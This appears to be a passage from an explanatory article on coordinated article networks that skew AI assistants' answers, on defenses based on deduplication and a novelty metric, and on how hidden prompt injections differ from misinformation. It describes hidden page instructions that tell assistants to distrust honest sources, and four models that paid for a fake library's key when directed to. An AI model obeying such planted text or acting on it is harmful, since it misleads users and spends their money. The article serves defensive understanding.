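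The network Tang and colleagues mapped deliberately creates this problem. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms, with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. On Bilibili, the study's main platform, the typical account had nine followers, so the articles had almost no human readers. For the bicycle brand alone, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles. Some pairs of accounts on different platforms regularly repeated each other's headlines, typically about half an hour apart.

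An assistant that compared ten of these pages would find ten sources in agreement. Across nine Chinese and American assistants, between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure covers only pages by known accounts, while the higher one covers every page that names the client, including some genuine coverage.

In a wider set of questions, assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brand in each category in 68%. Clients that paid for more articles were not named more often. The study can't show how often assistants would have named these brands without the articles.

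Software can reduce the effect by grouping copies and passing on only one from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. The share of copied falsehoods that phi4 accepted fell from more than half to 9%, and the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points.

Comparing wording doesn't find copies that someone has rewritten. For these, the team looked at how many of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later report were new:

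novelty = items in the later report that are not in the earlier one / all items in the later report

If a second review of the accounting programs contains ten such items and eight are already in the first, its novelty is 0.2. The team treated anything below 0.4 as a copy. This threshold caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had reworded and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the reports that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details. It also can't identify authors who agree on a falsehood and write about it separately, a problem that Metales and colleagues leave open.

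Tang and colleagues recommend looking at the accounts behind the pages, because the format of the articles changes but the coordinated posting continues. An ordinary reader can't easily do that, but can ask where each page got its information. If three reviews all attribute B's rating to the auditor, they count as one claim.

### Is this just misinformation?

Much of this is ordinary misinformation that would exist without AI. The false rating on the accounting page would mislead a person as well as an assistant, and both would need outside evidence to reject it. In the fact-checking experiment, false evidence also did far more damage than instructions.

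A hidden instruction is invisible to the reader, so a user who opens the accounting page to check the summary sees nothing wrong with it. It can also change how the assistant treats other pages. An order to distrust all other sources could suppress accurate information about A and C from honest sites, whereas a false rating affects what the user believes about B. And if the assistant has tools, an instruction can lead it to act, as the four models did when they paid for the fake library's key. A company that runs an assistant therefore has a security problem as well as an accuracy problem.

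The two often occur together. The fake library's page openly asked human visitors for the payment and gave AI agents hidden directions for making it. Some texts fit both descriptions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian discuss an invented refund approval, which is a false statement that can also lead an agent to pay.
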